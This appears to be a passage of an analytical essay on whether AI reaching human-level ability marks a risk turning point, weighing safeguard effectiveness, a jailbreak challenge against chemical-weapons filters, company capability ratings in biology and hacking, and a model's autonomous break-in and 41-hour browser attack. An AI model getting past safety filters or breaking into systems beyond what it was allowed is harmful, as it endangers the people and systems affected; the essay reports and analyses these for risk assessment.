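Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be fairly safe or dangerous. Without safeguards, a fairly safe model would have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a dangerous one would have a 20 percent chance. If there are no safeguards and a year passes without a catastrophe, the observer's probability that the model is fairly safe should rise from 50 to 55 percent. If safeguards prevent nine catastrophes in ten, the chance of a year without one is 99.9 percent for the fairly safe model and 98 percent for the dangerous one. The probability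 should then rise only to 50.5 percent, so the observer learns almost nothing from such a year.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards make a difference. Anthropic invited people to get past an early version of its filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four obtained answers to all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. These figures don't measure the strength of the filters Anthropic later put into use, which were different.

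The period before the stricter safeguards is more informative. Anthropic recalls that when it first committed to them, nearly anyone could find and use jailbreaks that worked on almost any question. For 14 months after Claude 3 passed 100, models at that level were available with only basic protections, and no catastrophe followed. This is evidence against the idea that matching the average person is enough to make AI catastrophic, but it is weaker evidence about the more capable models that came later. Few people want to cause mass deaths, and Anthropic expects a serious attempt to take weeks or months, so a year without a catastrophe would not be surprising even if the risk were substantial.

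The warnings don't prove that the danger was high, either. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had established that AI could help individuals make such weapons, and that there were no solid statistics for calculating the risk.

### The best case for each position

People who think parity is a turning point can reply that the average adult was always the wrong standard. OpenAI bases most of its warning levels for High in biology on what strong experts score. For example, 36 specialists averaged 22 percent on the virology test, the warning level was 31 percent, and Astra scored 56 percent. In this sense OpenAI does use human parity as a threshold, but it is parity with specialists in one field. These dates are also weak evidence about the most important version of the argument, in which AI takes over AI research, because OpenAI still rated Astra below High for self-improvement in September,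 and Anthropic's declaration in November is too recent for anyone to know what will follow.

People who see human level as one point on a longer scale can best support their view with how gradual the changes were and how long they continued. OpenAI gave its first High rating because of an accumulation of small steps, and GPT-5.3-Codex reached the same level in cybersecurity with a gain of three percentage points on one test. Hacking then went from High to Critical in seven months, about two years after models had passed the human average. The sudden improvement in Mythos fits this view less well, although a steady rise in the underlying skills could have produced it.

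The order of events favors monitoring particular capabilities. OpenAI's models reached High in biology seven months before they did in cybersecurity, then reached Critical in cybersecurity while biology stayed at High. A company could not have used a single date for "human level" to decide which safeguards to build first, and the drug-design model would not have appeared on a general scale at all. But every declaration about biology and cybersecurity came within a 16-month period when general scores were rising fast, so people could at least have used a general score as a sign that it was time to start looking for dangerous capabilities.

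People who doubt that intelligence is the main constraint can point to the quiet months after March 2024, and to the experts who found that novices would still need laboratory skills. The Hugging Face break-in also partly supports them, because it happened during a test that lacked the protections OpenAI used in its products. Hacking is the hardest case for their view. Astra's attack on the official browser took 41 hours in all and required a computer, the browser's source code and some common software tools, which are much easier to get than enriched uranium.
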